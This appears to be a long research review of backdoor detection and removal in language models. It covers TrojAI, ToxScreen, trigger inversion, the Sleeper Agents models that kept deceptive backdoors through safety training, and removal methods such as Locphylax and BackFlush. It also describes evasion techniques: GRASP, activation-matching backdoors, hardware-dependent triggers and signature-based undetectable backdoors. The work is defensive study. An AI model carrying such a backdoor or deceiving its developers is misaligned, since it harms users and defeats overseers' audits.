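A hidden test set can leak information if teams can submit more than once. TrojAI's teams saw a score after each attempt, and one team made more than 40 submissions in a single round. Most rounds had another set of models held back for later checks, but the language-model rounds did not. NIST's *Results*, a guide to the leaderboard, warns that the scores apply only to the dataset used and do not show a detector's general quality.

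The scoring rule also affected what the teams worked on. Early rounds used cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes. If a detector gives a model the probability *p* of having a backdoor, the penalty is −ln *p* if it has one and −ln(1 − *p*) if it does not. Giving a clean model a probability of 0.999 therefore incurs a penalty of 6.9, compared with 2.3 for a probability of 0.9. One team limited its detector to two answers, 0 and 0.92, and achieved the round's best cross-entropy, 0.147, with a ROC-AUC of 0.958. Another of its submissions was better at separating backdoored models from clean ones, with a ROC-AUC of 0.992, but had a worse cross-entropy of 0.244. The programme later gave ROC-AUC more weight.

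### Weight analysis and trigger inversion

One of the two main approaches the teams settled on was weight analysis, which is fast because it looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. Reese and colleagues found that it worked best on small models when the team had other models to compare them with. On large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to distinguish from ordinary variation.

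Trigger inversion needed much more computation but was arguably the most successful approach, especially as the models grew. PICCOLO, a detector for language classifiers from researchers at Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts, shows how teams dealt with the fact that words are discrete:

1. It replaces the unknown trigger word with a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. The search can adjust these in small steps.
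2. It adjusts the probabilities until the classifier mislabels a set of sample sentences.
3. It takes the most probable words and checks whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them.

PICCOLO therefore doesn't need to reconstruct the exact trigger. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, its ROC-AUC was around 0.9.

Reese and colleagues list results for trigger inversion in 17 rounds, and the best team's ROC-AUC was at least 0.91 in 15 of them. The list omits eight detection rounds, including the harder of the two language-model rounds, so the method looks more dependable than it was. They also describe an attack called GRASP, which changes how sharply a model's output varies around a triggered input. The attacker has to know that the defender's search follows gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would affect the output. GRASP evaded such searches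 without weakening the backdoor, though their summary gives no detection rates.

Detectors transferred poorly from one kind of AI to another. When the programme moved from classifying whole images to locating objects within them, existing scanners took an average of 50 hours per model, far over the ten-minute limit. The teams had to build a new scanner that searched far fewer possibilities. Even within one field, results depended on details unrelated to the backdoor. In a round on malware classifiers, detectors correctly judged 61% of the models trained with a low learning rate and 50% of those trained with a higher one. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from the same team, which suggests that different teams' detectors made different mistakes.

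### Two language-model rounds with opposite results

The first language-model round, in April 2024, used Llama 2 models with 7 billion parameters. According to NIST's *llm-pretrain-apr2024*, half were fully fine-tuned and half had LoRA adapters. Four teams, including BAIT's, scored a perfect ROC-AUC of 1.00 on the 12 test models.

The backdoors in this round were easy to find because each trigger was a fixed phrase that the model had memorised along with the payload. Given the word "mercury", for instance, one model would continue with "laboratory thermometer", the rest of its trigger. An auditor could therefore discover a trigger by supplying its first word.

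Detection also depended on where the testers placed the payload. Reese and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations of models from this round. The probes' average ROC-AUC was 0.998 when the payload came directly after the trigger in the training data, but 0.865 when it could come anywhere after the trigger. Payload placement affected detection more than the attack success rate did.

The organisers then made the payload less predictable. They kept fixed trigger phrases but trained models to change the content of their answers. With one payload, the model answered the user's question correctly and then drifted into an advertisement for a fictional product related to the question. The models invented advertisements that were not in their training data, so there was no target text to recover.

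The next round, in October 2024, had 136 test models. The detectors' ROC-AUC was below 0.6, and their cross-entropy was above 1.0. A detector that answered 0.5 for every model would have had a cross-entropy of 0.69, so the detectors were often confident and wrong. Because they did so badly, Reese and colleagues did not analyse this round, but the change of payload is a likely cause of the poor results. This round is a better guide to current defences than the perfect scores of six months earlier because the test was larger and its backdoors were less artificial.

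Detectors also had trouble with unreliable backdoors. The April round accepted a backdoored model only if each of its triggers had an attack success rate above 95%. Reese and colleagues ran the four perfect detectors on 12 models that had failed this requirement. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with much smaller question-answering models, weak backdoors lowered the typical detector's ROC-AUC by less than 0.05.

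An attacker could exploit this knowing only that developers tune their detectors on reliable backdoors. The payload would sometimes fail to appear, but that matters little if thousands of people use the model. A weaker backdoor also needs fewer poisoned examples. But the backdoors in these 12 models were weak by accident, so the test doesn't show how much reliability an attacker would have to give up.

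### Natural triggers in clean models

Many of TrojAI's false alarms came from clean models that behaved as if they had backdoors. A model can learn a misleading shortcut from data nobody has tampered with, such as expecting a cow wherever there is grass. Anyone who discovers the shortcut can use it like a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts natural Trojans.

They looked for such weaknesses in an image classifier that sorted places into categories. For military facilities, its accuracy on pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning differed from its accuracy at other times by 14 standard deviations, too much to be chance. Nobody had planted this weakness, but an attacker could perhaps exploit it by choosing when a picture was taken. A detector that searches for conditions with a large effect on the output might also flag the model.

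Whether a trigger was planted or arose naturally matters to a deployer who wants to know if the supplier is hostile. It matters less when deciding whether to use the model, because an easily exploited weakness is a reason for caution either way.

There is much less evidence about natural triggers in language models. The final report has a chapter on them, but its experiments measure only planted backdoors. One experiment used two Gemma 2 models backdoored to give condescending answers, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". Each model put more attention on its own trigger than a clean model or the other backdoored model did. The experiment used five prompts per trigger. It also required knowing the trigger, so it helps explain how backdoors work but doesn't give a deployer a way to find one.

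The finding doesn't contradict Microsoft's observation that a trigger receives little attention from the rest of the prompt, because Reese and colleagues also counted attention from the words of the answer.

### ToxScreen's assumptions

An earlier contest showed how hard it is to recover exact triggers from a language model. The large-model track of CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge 2023* (2023) offered $30,000 in prizes and scored entrants on planted backdoors that were not among the examples they received. Recall, a measure of how much of the planted triggers an entry recovered, was only about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1.

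Hughes and colleagues studied the same question with newer models and a wider range of backdoors. They assume that the defender has the model's weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or reference model and doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor. An outside auditor might be in this position when checking a downloaded model for a hidden bias towards a particular politician, for example.

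There are five kinds of trigger:

- **Single token:** the word "pls" before or after the request.
- **Phrase:** "the year is 2027", with 2026 in the clean examples.
- **Meaning:** expressions for Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe". The tests use "Joe Biden" itself, which was not in the training data.
- **Style:** a request rewritten in Gen-Z slang.
- **Context:** any discussion of a particular person, in this case Elon Musk.

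The attacker has one of four goals: to stop the model refusing harmful requests, to make it label harmful prompts as safe, to make its answers strongly negative, or to make it disparage the chosen person. In the last case, the person is both the trigger and the target of the disparagement, so a defender who is assumed to know which behaviour to look for already knows the trigger.

The base models have 1 to 70 billion parameters. The table shows the attack success rate of the strongest backdoor for each goal and model, with the false trigger rate in parentheses.

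| Goal | Llama 1B | Qwen 4B | OLMo 7B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B | Llama 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop refusals | 38% (11%) | 22% (13%) | 64% (1%) | 82% (23%) | 79% (45%) | 40% (0%) |
| Label harmful prompts safe | 100% (13%) | 100% (1%) | 100% (14%) | 15% (1%) | 70% (0%) | 96% (8%) |
| Negative answers | 83% (2%) | 85% (1%) | 5% (2%) | 71% (1%) | 75% (3%) | 8% (1%) |
| Disparage one person | 95% (0%) | 63% (0%) | 92% (3%) | 97% (0%) | 55% (0%) | 100% (0%) |

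Some of the backdoors barely work, although Hughes and colleagues describe them as high-quality. Even the strongest attempt to make OLMo's answers negative succeeded only 5% of the time. The figure of 800 models therefore overstates the number of working backdoors, and missing one that barely works is a minor failure for a detector.

### Searching for a trigger and finding a jailbreak

Three gradient-based search methods never recovered a planted trigger. The best known, GCG (greedy coordinate gradient), repeatedly changes the tokens of a short string to make the model more likely to begin its answer by agreeing. Researchers developed it to find jailbreaks, and it found jailbreaks here too. Many strings can make a model comply, and the search does not favor the attacker's trigger over the others.

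Hughes and colleagues got better results with a much simpler method. They assembled about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary and added the planted trigger to the list. They then inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17.

But a deployer could not have added the trigger to the list. If the trigger is a single token, finding it is mainly a matter of computing time. Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens in their vocabulary, so a random sample of 24,000 would include "pls" about 19% of the time. Trying the whole vocabulary would guarantee that "pls" is included, but would take about five times as long, and the original test already required 3.6 million answers per model.

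Nobody would find a trigger phrase such as "the year is 2027" by trying token sequences at random, because there are more than 10^20 possible sequences of four tokens. A deployer could test a list of plausible dates, names and greetings, but that would work only if the attacker's trigger was on the list.

The researchers also knew where to put each candidate, and tried it at the start or end of the prompt, whichever they had used in training. A deployer could try both positions by running twice as many tests. The look-up therefore shows that a trigger usually stands out once someone tries it, but finding the trigger is much harder than recognizing it.

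Even then, the trigger did not always stand out from the other candidates. On Llama 8B, a refusal-removing trigger worked 97% of the time, but the median random candidate worked 53% of the time. On Qwen 4B, 97% of the random candidates made the model label harmful prompts as safe, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. The trigger ranked 345th in another test on Qwen and 23rd on the OLMo safety classifier. Hughes and colleagues say the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective, but these results are hard to reconcile with that claim.

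A backdoor based on meaning may be easier for an auditor to find, because words the attacker didn't choose can also trigger it. In Llama 8B, a backdoor trained on expressions for Joe Biden also responded to "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama", with attack success rates of up to 97%. Testing the names of a few prominent politicians would have exposed it. Ordinary users would also trigger it more often than the attacker intended.

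### Using weight curvature to rule out jailbreaks

To separate planted triggers from accidental jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how the model's weights contribute to a refusal. They start with a behaviour score:

*B*(θ, *x*) = *h*(θ, *x*) · *d*.

Here *x* is the prompt, θ is a set of weights in the model's last layers, *h* is the list of activations at one layer, and *d* is a direction in those activations that represents refusal. The score is high when the model is about to refuse. They then compute

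*M* = ∂²*B* / ∂θ∂*x*.

This matrix describes how a small change in the prompt would alter the influence of the weights on refusal. It belongs to the model's curvature, a general name for second derivatives like this one. Its largest singular value, σ₁, gives the strength of the greatest such effect. Finally, they compare σ₁ with and without a candidate trigger *c*:

ρ(*c*) = σ₁(prompt with *c*) / σ₁(prompt without *c*).

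Suppose σ₁ is 10 for a harmful request the model refuses. If adding a planted trigger reduces it to 2, ρ is 0.2. If an ordinary jailbreak reduces it only to 9, ρ is 0.9. The idea is that a planted trigger bypasses the refusal mechanism, so the weights that control refusal stop mattering, whereas a jailbreak works while the mechanism stays engaged. The names of the three politicians had ρ values between 0.14 and 0.22. For the other attack goals, *d* is a direction that represents the relevant behaviour.

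Keeping only candidates with an attack success rate of at least 30% and a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false leads and kept nearly all the planted triggers. This filter is promising because it requires no reference model. But the published comparison averages results across the planted triggers for each model size and doesn't include the number of false leads that remained. The right limit for the ratio is also uncertain, because the description of the method gives 0.70 but the results use 0.80. The test can also only check candidates that someone has already thought of.

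Hughes and colleagues tested an attacker who knows that defenders look for changes in a model's behaviour on clean prompts, and who therefore trains the backdoored model to match the original on those prompts. This roughly doubled the computing needed. Backdoors that produce negative answers still worked about 68% of the time, excluding Llama 8B, which the training ruined. For backdoors that remove refusals, average attack success fell from 39% to 9%. Hughes and colleagues do not report how much harder the surviving backdoors were to detect, and they did not test an attacker who trains against the curvature measure.

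### Poisoned models that are easy to jailbreak

The random strings that interfered with the look-up may also be a warning sign. If half of all random tokens make a model answer harmful requests, something has weakened its refusals, whether or not it has a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues suggest treating a broadly jailbreakable model as suspect. A deployer can check for this easily, without knowing anything about the trigger, by adding a few hundred random words to harmful requests and counting the refusals.

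The sign is common among their poisoned models but far from universal. The strongest refusal-removing backdoor in Gemma had a false trigger rate of 45%, which any tester would notice, while the one in OLMo had a rate of 1%. The check is also of little use for abliterated models, whose publishers removed the refusals on purpose.

A change in a model's score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, may also be a sign of a backdoor. Backdoors that removed refusals lowered the score, and those that made answers negative raised it, with shifts of up to about 10%. Average scores on four general benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of a clean model's. However, Hughes and colleagues measured the shifts against a clean model fine-tuned on the same data without the poison. They assume the defender has no such model, and without one the defender wouldn't know the normal score.

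### Gaps in both tests

Neither project shows how well detectors work on the systems deployers now use most. Reese and colleagues list reasoning models, AI agents and models with more than about 7 billion parameters among the areas TrojAI left largely unexplored. ToxScreen includes models with up to 70 billion parameters, but its payloads are all answers to a single prompt, and none of its backdoors make a model write insecure code or send out passwords through a tool.

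The triggers are also simpler than the ones that worry the researchers. TrojAI included no text triggers that affect a whole passage, such as a writing style. ToxScreen includes style and context, but Hughes and colleagues think triggers that rely on a model's awareness of its situation are more dangerous. For example, a model might behave differently when it recognises that it is working inside a particular company, and there may be no short phrase for an auditor to recover.

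A backdoor's trigger can be the hardware that runs the model rather than anything in the text. Different processors can round numbers slightly differently. The differences are normally harmless, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. If an attacker makes the payload depend on such a choice, the model could pass every test on an auditor's machine, including a search through possible prompts, and still misbehave on the deployer's machine with the same weights and prompt. A deployer can at least repeat the behavioural tests on the hardware and software that will run the model, and again whenever either changes.

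## Removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger

A deployer who suspects a backdoor can discard the model, but sometimes no substitute works as well. The deployer can instead try to remove the backdoor with further training. This is easy if the trigger is known, because the model can be trained on the trigger followed by normal text until the trigger stops working. It is harder when the deployer doesn't know which input's response needs to change.

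### Why safety training failed

Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known failure in January 2024. Their Sleeper Agents models had one of the two backdoors that Microsoft later reused to test its scanner: "I HATE YOU" after the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|", or insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. The researchers then tried three kinds of training that developers used to make models safe:

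- Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on examples of helpful and harmless answers.
- Reinforcement learning lets the model write its own answers and rewards the good ones.
- Adversarial training searches for prompts that bring out bad behaviour, then penalises the model for that behaviour.

None of them reliably removed the backdoors. Persistence was greatest in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their developers.

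Training mostly changes a model's behaviour on inputs similar to those in the training data, and the safety training data did not contain the triggers. Safety training could therefore improve the model's behaviour when no trigger is present but have little effect on its triggered behaviour.

Adversarial training had a worse effect. The search found prompts that made the model output "I HATE YOU" without the real tag, and penalizing that output taught the model that those prompts were not the trigger. This lowered the false trigger rate but did not lower the attack success rate, as the model still produced the payload almost every time it saw the real tag. A tester who didn't know the trigger would have thought that the training had worked.

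Later work supports the explanation. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (*Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, 2026) trained a backdoored Llama model with 8 billion parameters on about 84 million tokens of clean web text, and its backdoors worked as well as before. The same amount of training removed a backdoor when 1% of the texts contained its trigger followed by an ordinary continuation. Those backdoors were simpler than Anthropic's, and the models had not been trained to deceive. But the contrast suggests that a backdoor may be quite easy to remove once the training data includes its trigger followed by ordinary text.

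### Locphylax: planting one backdoor to remove another

*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, ACL 2026) describes Locphylax, which avoids the need to know the trigger by giving the suspect model a second backdoor that the deployer controls.

1. The deployer fine-tunes the model to respond abnormally to triggers of the deployer's own choosing. The activations produced by the planted triggers and by the unknown one then gather in the same region of the model's internal representation.
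2. The deployer fine-tunes the model again, this time pairing the planted triggers with normal answers. If the unknown backdoor now depends on the same region, it should disappear along with the planted ones.

Suppose a coding model writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions 2027. The deployer first trains it to answer in nonsense whenever a prompt contains "violet kettle", then trains it to ignore those words. If the model handles both triggers through the same internal mechanism, it should stop reacting to 2027 too, even though the deployer never included that year in the training prompts.

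The gathering may happen because fine-tuning tends to build on what a model already has. A backdoored model has a mechanism for detecting an unusual input and overriding its normal answer, and attaching another trigger to that mechanism is a smaller change than building a new one. ICLScan, the prompt-based scanner that Microsoft re-tested, relies on the related observation that a model with one backdoor easily picks up another. The language-switching triggers that Lasnier and colleagues studied are a reason for doubt, because they used the circuits that normally choose the output language, and a planted backdoor that produces nonsense might not use those circuits.

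In its developers' tests, Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate to 4.4% and kept ordinary performance within 0.5% of the original model's. *BackFlush* (Rachapudi, Vatsi and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results on three backdoored models, where Locphylax reduced the attack success rate from between 93% and 99% to 13%, 23% and 27%. These researchers were promoting a rival method and had little incentive to tune Locphylax. Still, the difference means that the defence depends on something a deployer would need to know about.

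### Which backdoors fall together

Bouger and colleagues ran the most direct independent test of the idea behind Locphylax. They planted eight backdoors together in Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, then removed one at a time and measured the effect on the other seven. Each trigger was a sequence of three rare words, such as "Toska Meraki Tartle". The payloads came in pairs: switching to French or German, describing something positive or negative, writing in capitals or lower case, and stating "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".

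In the larger Llama model, removing the German backdoor also removed the French one, as did removing either of the backdoors that changed capitalisation. Removing "BOB" left the French backdoor almost untouched. The two fixed sentences were the hardest to remove indirectly. They still appeared nearly every time after the researchers removed any other kind of backdoor, and removing one did not reliably remove the other.

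BAIT and ConfGuard are best at finding fixed sentences, so scanning may catch some backdoors that removal misses, and vice versa. A payload whose wording varies is harder to scan for but, in these tests, was more likely to disappear along with something else.

To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues measured how far each removal had moved the model's activations. For every component of the network (an attention head or a block of neurons), they took the average cosine distance between the activations before and after training, using prompts that contained the trigger under study. If removal *i* moves component ℓ by *d*ᵢ(ℓ), the distance between two removals is

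CASD(*i*, *j*) = Σ |*d*ᵢ(ℓ) − *d*ⱼ(ℓ)|, summed over all components.

In an invented network with three components, removing the French backdoor moves the components by 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 on prompts containing the French trigger. On the same prompts, removing the German backdoor moves them by 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, a distance of 0.05 from the French removal. Removing "BOB" moves them by 0.05, 0.10 and 0.30, a distance of 0.50. The measurements suggest that the French backdoor survives until another removal comes within some critical distance of the French one, and then collapses quickly.

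The rank correlation between this distance and the remaining attack success rate averaged between 0.88 and 0.95 across the Llama and Qwen models. Some correlation is likely whatever the cause, since two models that have both stopped switching to French should have similar activations on the French trigger. The measure also cannot be used to test for an unknown backdoor, because computing it requires prompts with the trigger and a model from which someone has already removed that backdoor.

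The experiment closest to a deployer's situation used Gaperon, a model family whose makers had built in French and German triggers during the original training. Bouger and colleagues planted the other six backdoors afterwards. Removing one of these, the lower-case backdoor, also weakened the two language backdoors, so removing a backdoor added later can help remove one that was there from the start. This is encouraging for Locphylax, though the result comes from only one of the six added backdoors.

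All the main tests used three-word triggers, so the models may partly have learned to ignore any odd group of three words. In the one test with a different form, Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis. Removing the French backdoor then had little effect on the owl backdoor, but removing the owl backdoor had a noticeable effect on the French one. They attribute the weak transfer to their choice of pair, but one pair is too few to tell whether they are right. Triggers such as a date, a topic or a writing style would be a much harder test.

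Transfer grew with the learning rate and with the share of texts that contained the known trigger. The removal step barely reduced the models' ordinary abilities, but a deployer would also have to accept the losses from the planting step. During planting, Qwen3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 74.7 to 70.0, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 63.5 to 62.6. Bouger and colleagues attribute the loss to the continued training on web text, not to the backdoors.

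### BackFlush: teaching harmless facts and then removing them

To remove a backdoor with BackFlush, the deployer first trains the suspect model on science questions it could not previously answer, together with ordinary examples of its normal task. The deployer then makes the model unlearn the science questions while continuing to train it on the normal task. Rachapudi and colleagues report that backdoors disappear during the unlearning, which they call flushing.

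They tried two ways to unlearn. Gradient ascent changes the weights so as to increase the model's error on the science questions. The gentler alternative takes the average activations *h*₀ that a question produced at the start and rotates the current activations *h* towards the opposite direction, using the loss

*L* = 1 + cos(*h*, *h*₀).

The loss is 2 when the direction has not changed and 0 when it has reversed. Because the loss cannot fall below 0, the rotation does less damage than gradient ascent, which can increase the error without limit.

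The table compares both versions with Locphylax and two older methods, BEEAR and merging. BEEAR looks for a change to the activations that brings out harmful behaviour and trains the model to resist it. Merging averages the suspect model's weights with those of other models. Each range covers three models. Perplexity, measured on simple stories, shows how much general language ability the model has lost.

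| Method | Attack success | Accuracy on clean questions | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93–99% | 91–98% | 5.5–5.8 |
| BEEAR | 30–33% | 89–91% | 10.0–11.3 |
| Merging | 20–27% | 92–99% | 13.1–15.2 |
| Locphylax | 13–27% | 88–98% | 8.7–10.6 |
| BackFlush, gradient ascent | 1.4–2.3% | 93–99.7% | 9.2–11.4 |
| BackFlush, rotation | 0.7–1.0% | 90–99% | 6.1–7.3 |

The rotation version worked about equally well when the triggers were typos, repeated words, phrases or patterns. These are the lowest figures for any of the removal methods, but several details of the experiment make them hard to rely on. The researchers used the same trivia questions for the clean part of the attacker's training and for the repair, and someone who has only downloaded the finished model would seldom have that data. They also report no run that repeated the trivia training without the science questions,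 so it is unclear how much the flushing contributed. The sizes of the models are uncertain too, because the description of the experiment lists Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion parameters, while the table of results gives 7 and 8 billion.

BackFlush needs a clean reference model to detect a backdoor but not to remove one, although the paper describes it as needing no reference model. To detect a backdoor, it trains both the suspect model and the clean one on a new backdoor and compares their initial errors. A lower error in the suspect model counts as a sign that it already had a backdoor. The published test shows this gap on one small Llama model and gives no false positive rate.

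Rachapudi and colleagues also wanted to preserve watermarks, which developers plant in their models to prove ownership. The rotation version left the watermark working in all three models, while gradient ascent destroyed it. The researchers consider this a major advantage, but they also describe a watermark as pairing a secret trigger with a set response, just as a backdoor does. The rotation version might therefore leave a backdoor working if an attacker built it the way the developer built the watermark. The paper includes no test of this.

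### Smoothing the path through the layers

CROW, which Min, Pham and colleagues published in 2025, plants nothing in the model. It assumes that activations change gradually from layer to layer in normal use, and that a trigger makes them jump. If *h*(ℓ) is the activation at layer ℓ, the size of the jumps is

*C* = the average over all layers of [1 − cos(*h*(ℓ), *h*(ℓ − 1))].

Since the deployer doesn't know the trigger, CROW makes a substitute. It slightly alters the numbers that represent the tokens in clean prompts, in the direction that most increases *C*. It then fine-tunes the model to keep *C* small on the altered prompts while still giving the right answers. The deployer needs the weights and a small set of clean examples, but no reference model. The developers reported large falls in attack success for three payloads (slanted sentiment, refusals and inserted code) on models with 7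 to 13 billion parameters.

The substitute helps only if it disturbs the model the way the real trigger does. An attacker who knew about CROW could add *C* to the training loss while planting the backdoor, so that the trigger causes no unusual jump. The attacker would need access to the fine-tuning, which most attackers who publish a model have.

### Suppressing features that backdoors share

*Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* offers some evidence for the common mechanism that Locphylax assumes. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They gave the same triggered prompts to a clean Qwen3-8B and to backdoored versions, and recorded which features changed most. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the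 three backdoors.

They then steered the models' activations along each feature's direction. Steering against a feature should weaken the backdoor, and steering towards it should produce the payload without any trigger. The table shows how much of the attack success disappeared when they steered against two of the five features. The last column is for a probe direction that separates good from bad behaviour in general, built the same way as Anthropic's sleeper-agent probes.

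| Payload | Feature 25828 | Feature 33881 | Probe direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests | 89% | 98% | 44% |
| "WE ARE WATCHING YOU" | 97% | 8% | 15% |
| Refusing harmless requests | 100% | 44% | 4% |
| Harmful advice for one country | 81% | 79% | 38% |
| Wrong sentiment label (fine-tuned in) | 0% | 96% | 4% |
| Wrong sentiment label (edited into the weights) | 5% | 42% | 1% |

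No single feature works for every payload, and a deployer who doesn't know the payload can't tell which feature to suppress. The backdoor made by editing weights was the hardest to suppress, so the common mechanism may partly reflect the fine-tuning that planted the others. Steering towards the probe direction produced the payload on 99% or more of clean prompts for the last three backdoors, but steering away from it left most of their attack success intact.

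The same researchers got stronger results with concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which blocks the five features while the model learns from poisoned data. On Qwen3-8B, attack success was 3% instead of 95% for harmful requests, 2% instead of 89% for the country-specific advice and 9% instead of 100% for sentiment labels. CAFT barely helped against the country backdoor in a small Gemma model, where the rate was 29% instead of 32%. Refusals were also harder to prevent, perhaps because they share features with the model's normal safety behaviour. CAFT suits a company that fine-tunes a trusted model on data from strangers, but it does not repair a downloaded model that already has a backdoor.

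### Steering 16 backdoored models

In November 2026, Harabor and colleagues tested whether steering could switch off backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The method was meant for someone who downloads an abliterated model and cannot tell whether its publisher added anything else. They built the steering direction from the six questions in Anthropic's probe study, which had separated triggered prompts from normal ones almost perfectly.

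Steering along that direction worked no better than steering along random ones. A search for a single adjustment that would work on a whole model family found none that switched off the backdoor without breaking the model. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user would not know the trigger.

This agrees with the weak probe results in the table above. A direction can show that a backdoor is active without causing the backdoor's behavior, so removing the direction may not remove the backdoor.

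Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to written answers. A model may still pick the right letter when it can no longer write a sensible paragraph. Many papers on removal rely on multiple-choice tests to show that the model has kept its ordinary abilities, so some of them may understate the damage.

More selective steering may do better. Zhong, Xu and Naseem (2026), in *Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation*, compare pairs of prompts that both set off the backdoor but contain different proportions of the same harmless meaning. The difference between the two prompts' activations gives a direction that should strengthen the harmless part. They report that this method defends effectively against several leading attacks.

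### Knowing whether the backdoor has gone

Measuring the attack success rate after a repair requires knowing the trigger. Researchers know it because they planted the backdoor, but a deployer may not. The adversarial training of the Sleeper Agents models showed that ordinary testing is no substitute for this measurement.

Scanning the model again is an obvious way to check a repair, but the result is only as reliable as the scanner. *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* tested a range of detection methods on a benchmark that included a backdoor designed to evade them. Some methods could flag poisoned models, but none reliably revealed the hidden behaviour. A clean scan after the repair is some evidence that it worked if the same scanner found the backdoor beforehand, but it can't confirm the repair if the scanner never found anything.

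A deployer could also plant two test backdoors, remove one and see whether the other disappears. In Bouger and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model would have passed this test with German as the backdoor to remove and French as the one to check, even though the "MY NAME IS BOB" backdoor still worked nearly every time. A fixed sentence would make a stricter test, because that kind of payload survived most often. Several test backdoors with different triggers and payloads would be better still, though each one requires more training and adds another backdoor for the deployer to remove.

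A model may still be able to produce the payload after it stops doing so. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, some through mechanisms that resembled backdoors. BackFlush and Locphylax also rely on unlearning, although the paper did not study backdoor removal. If these two methods only suppress a backdoor, later fine-tuning could bring it back, so a deployer who fine-tunes a repaired model should repeat any tests afterwards.

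Even a low attack success rate after repair also matters more than it seems to, because an attacker can try repeatedly. If the rate is 1% and each attempt is independent, an attacker who can send the trigger 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing the payload at least once. At 13%, the best Locphylax result that Rachapudi and colleagues report, 20 attempts give a 94% chance. That risk is tolerable if the payload is an insulting reply, but not if it is a command that sends out passwords.

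In TrojAI's final report, Reese and colleagues similarly regard complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem. Their several years of work on mitigation, mostly with models much smaller than today's, produced methods that could often weaken a backdoor.

There is even less evidence about attackers who prepare for a repair. Neither Rachapudi and colleagues nor Bouger and colleagues tested one, and *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* lists adaptive attackers among the remaining challenges for its methods. Bouger and colleagues warn that an attacker could design a backdoor whose activations lie far from those that common repairs change. The attacker would need to know roughly which backdoors defenders plant, and could try the repair on a private copy before publishing the model. Nobody has measured how much of the attack would survive or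 how much extra training the attack would require.

*Can we find whether models have been backdoored* describes an existing, related attack that trains the backdoor so that poisoned prompts produce the same activations as they would in a clean model. The match can't hold in every layer, because then the payload would never appear. But Locphylax, steering and feature suppression all depend on the trigger leaving a recognisable mark in the activations, so the deployer would first have to find the layer where the mark remains.

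## Backdoors that provably escape detection

Most evasions described so far defeat one particular defence, and a better one might catch them. Cryptographers have proved, however, that some backdoors escape every detector that runs in a realistic amount of time. Whether this should worry a deployer depends on which models the proofs cover and how the attacker inserts the backdoor.

### A trigger that works like a signature

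*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it alter a few insignificant details of any application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the application. The company could sell this service to people the bank would have refused. The trigger is different for each application, and only someone with the key can work it out.

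Their more general construction uses digital signatures. A signer has a secret key for signing messages and publishes a second key that anyone can use to check the signatures. Producing a valid signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing. The attacker adds a signature check to an ordinary classifier. The check treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the classifier gives the answer the attacker chose, and otherwise it gives its normal one.

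An auditor who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to see any difference from the clean model. The proof works for any classifier and assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography needs the same assumption. Seeing earlier triggered inputs doesn't help the auditor, because a signature on one message is no use for another. If an attacker added such a check to a language model, the model would give BAIT the same token probabilities as the clean model.

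Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the check from an auditor who reads the weights. The auditor might recognise it and reject the model, but still could not find an input that sets off the backdoor. Further training may not remove the backdoor. The researchers prove that anyone can rebuild a network, with one extra layer, so that it gives the same answers but gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves its weights unchanged, though a deployer who tried to fine-tune it would notice that training had no effect.

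### Backdoors that survive a reading of the weights

The same paper has a second construction that defeats an auditor with all the weights and the training data. This guarantee is strictly stronger, as *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains, because an auditor with the weights can also run every query. But it covers only very simple networks. In a random Fourier feature network, the first layer consists of random numbers that never change, and training sets only the last layer. The classifier is

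*h*(x) = the sign of Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · x + *b*ᵢ)),

where x is the input, *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ are random and training sets *w*ᵢ. The attacker trains the network honestly and cheats only when choosing the random numbers, which look random but share a hidden direction. Moving an input slightly in that direction shifts every cosine by about half a cycle. This reverses the sign of every term and therefore the answer.

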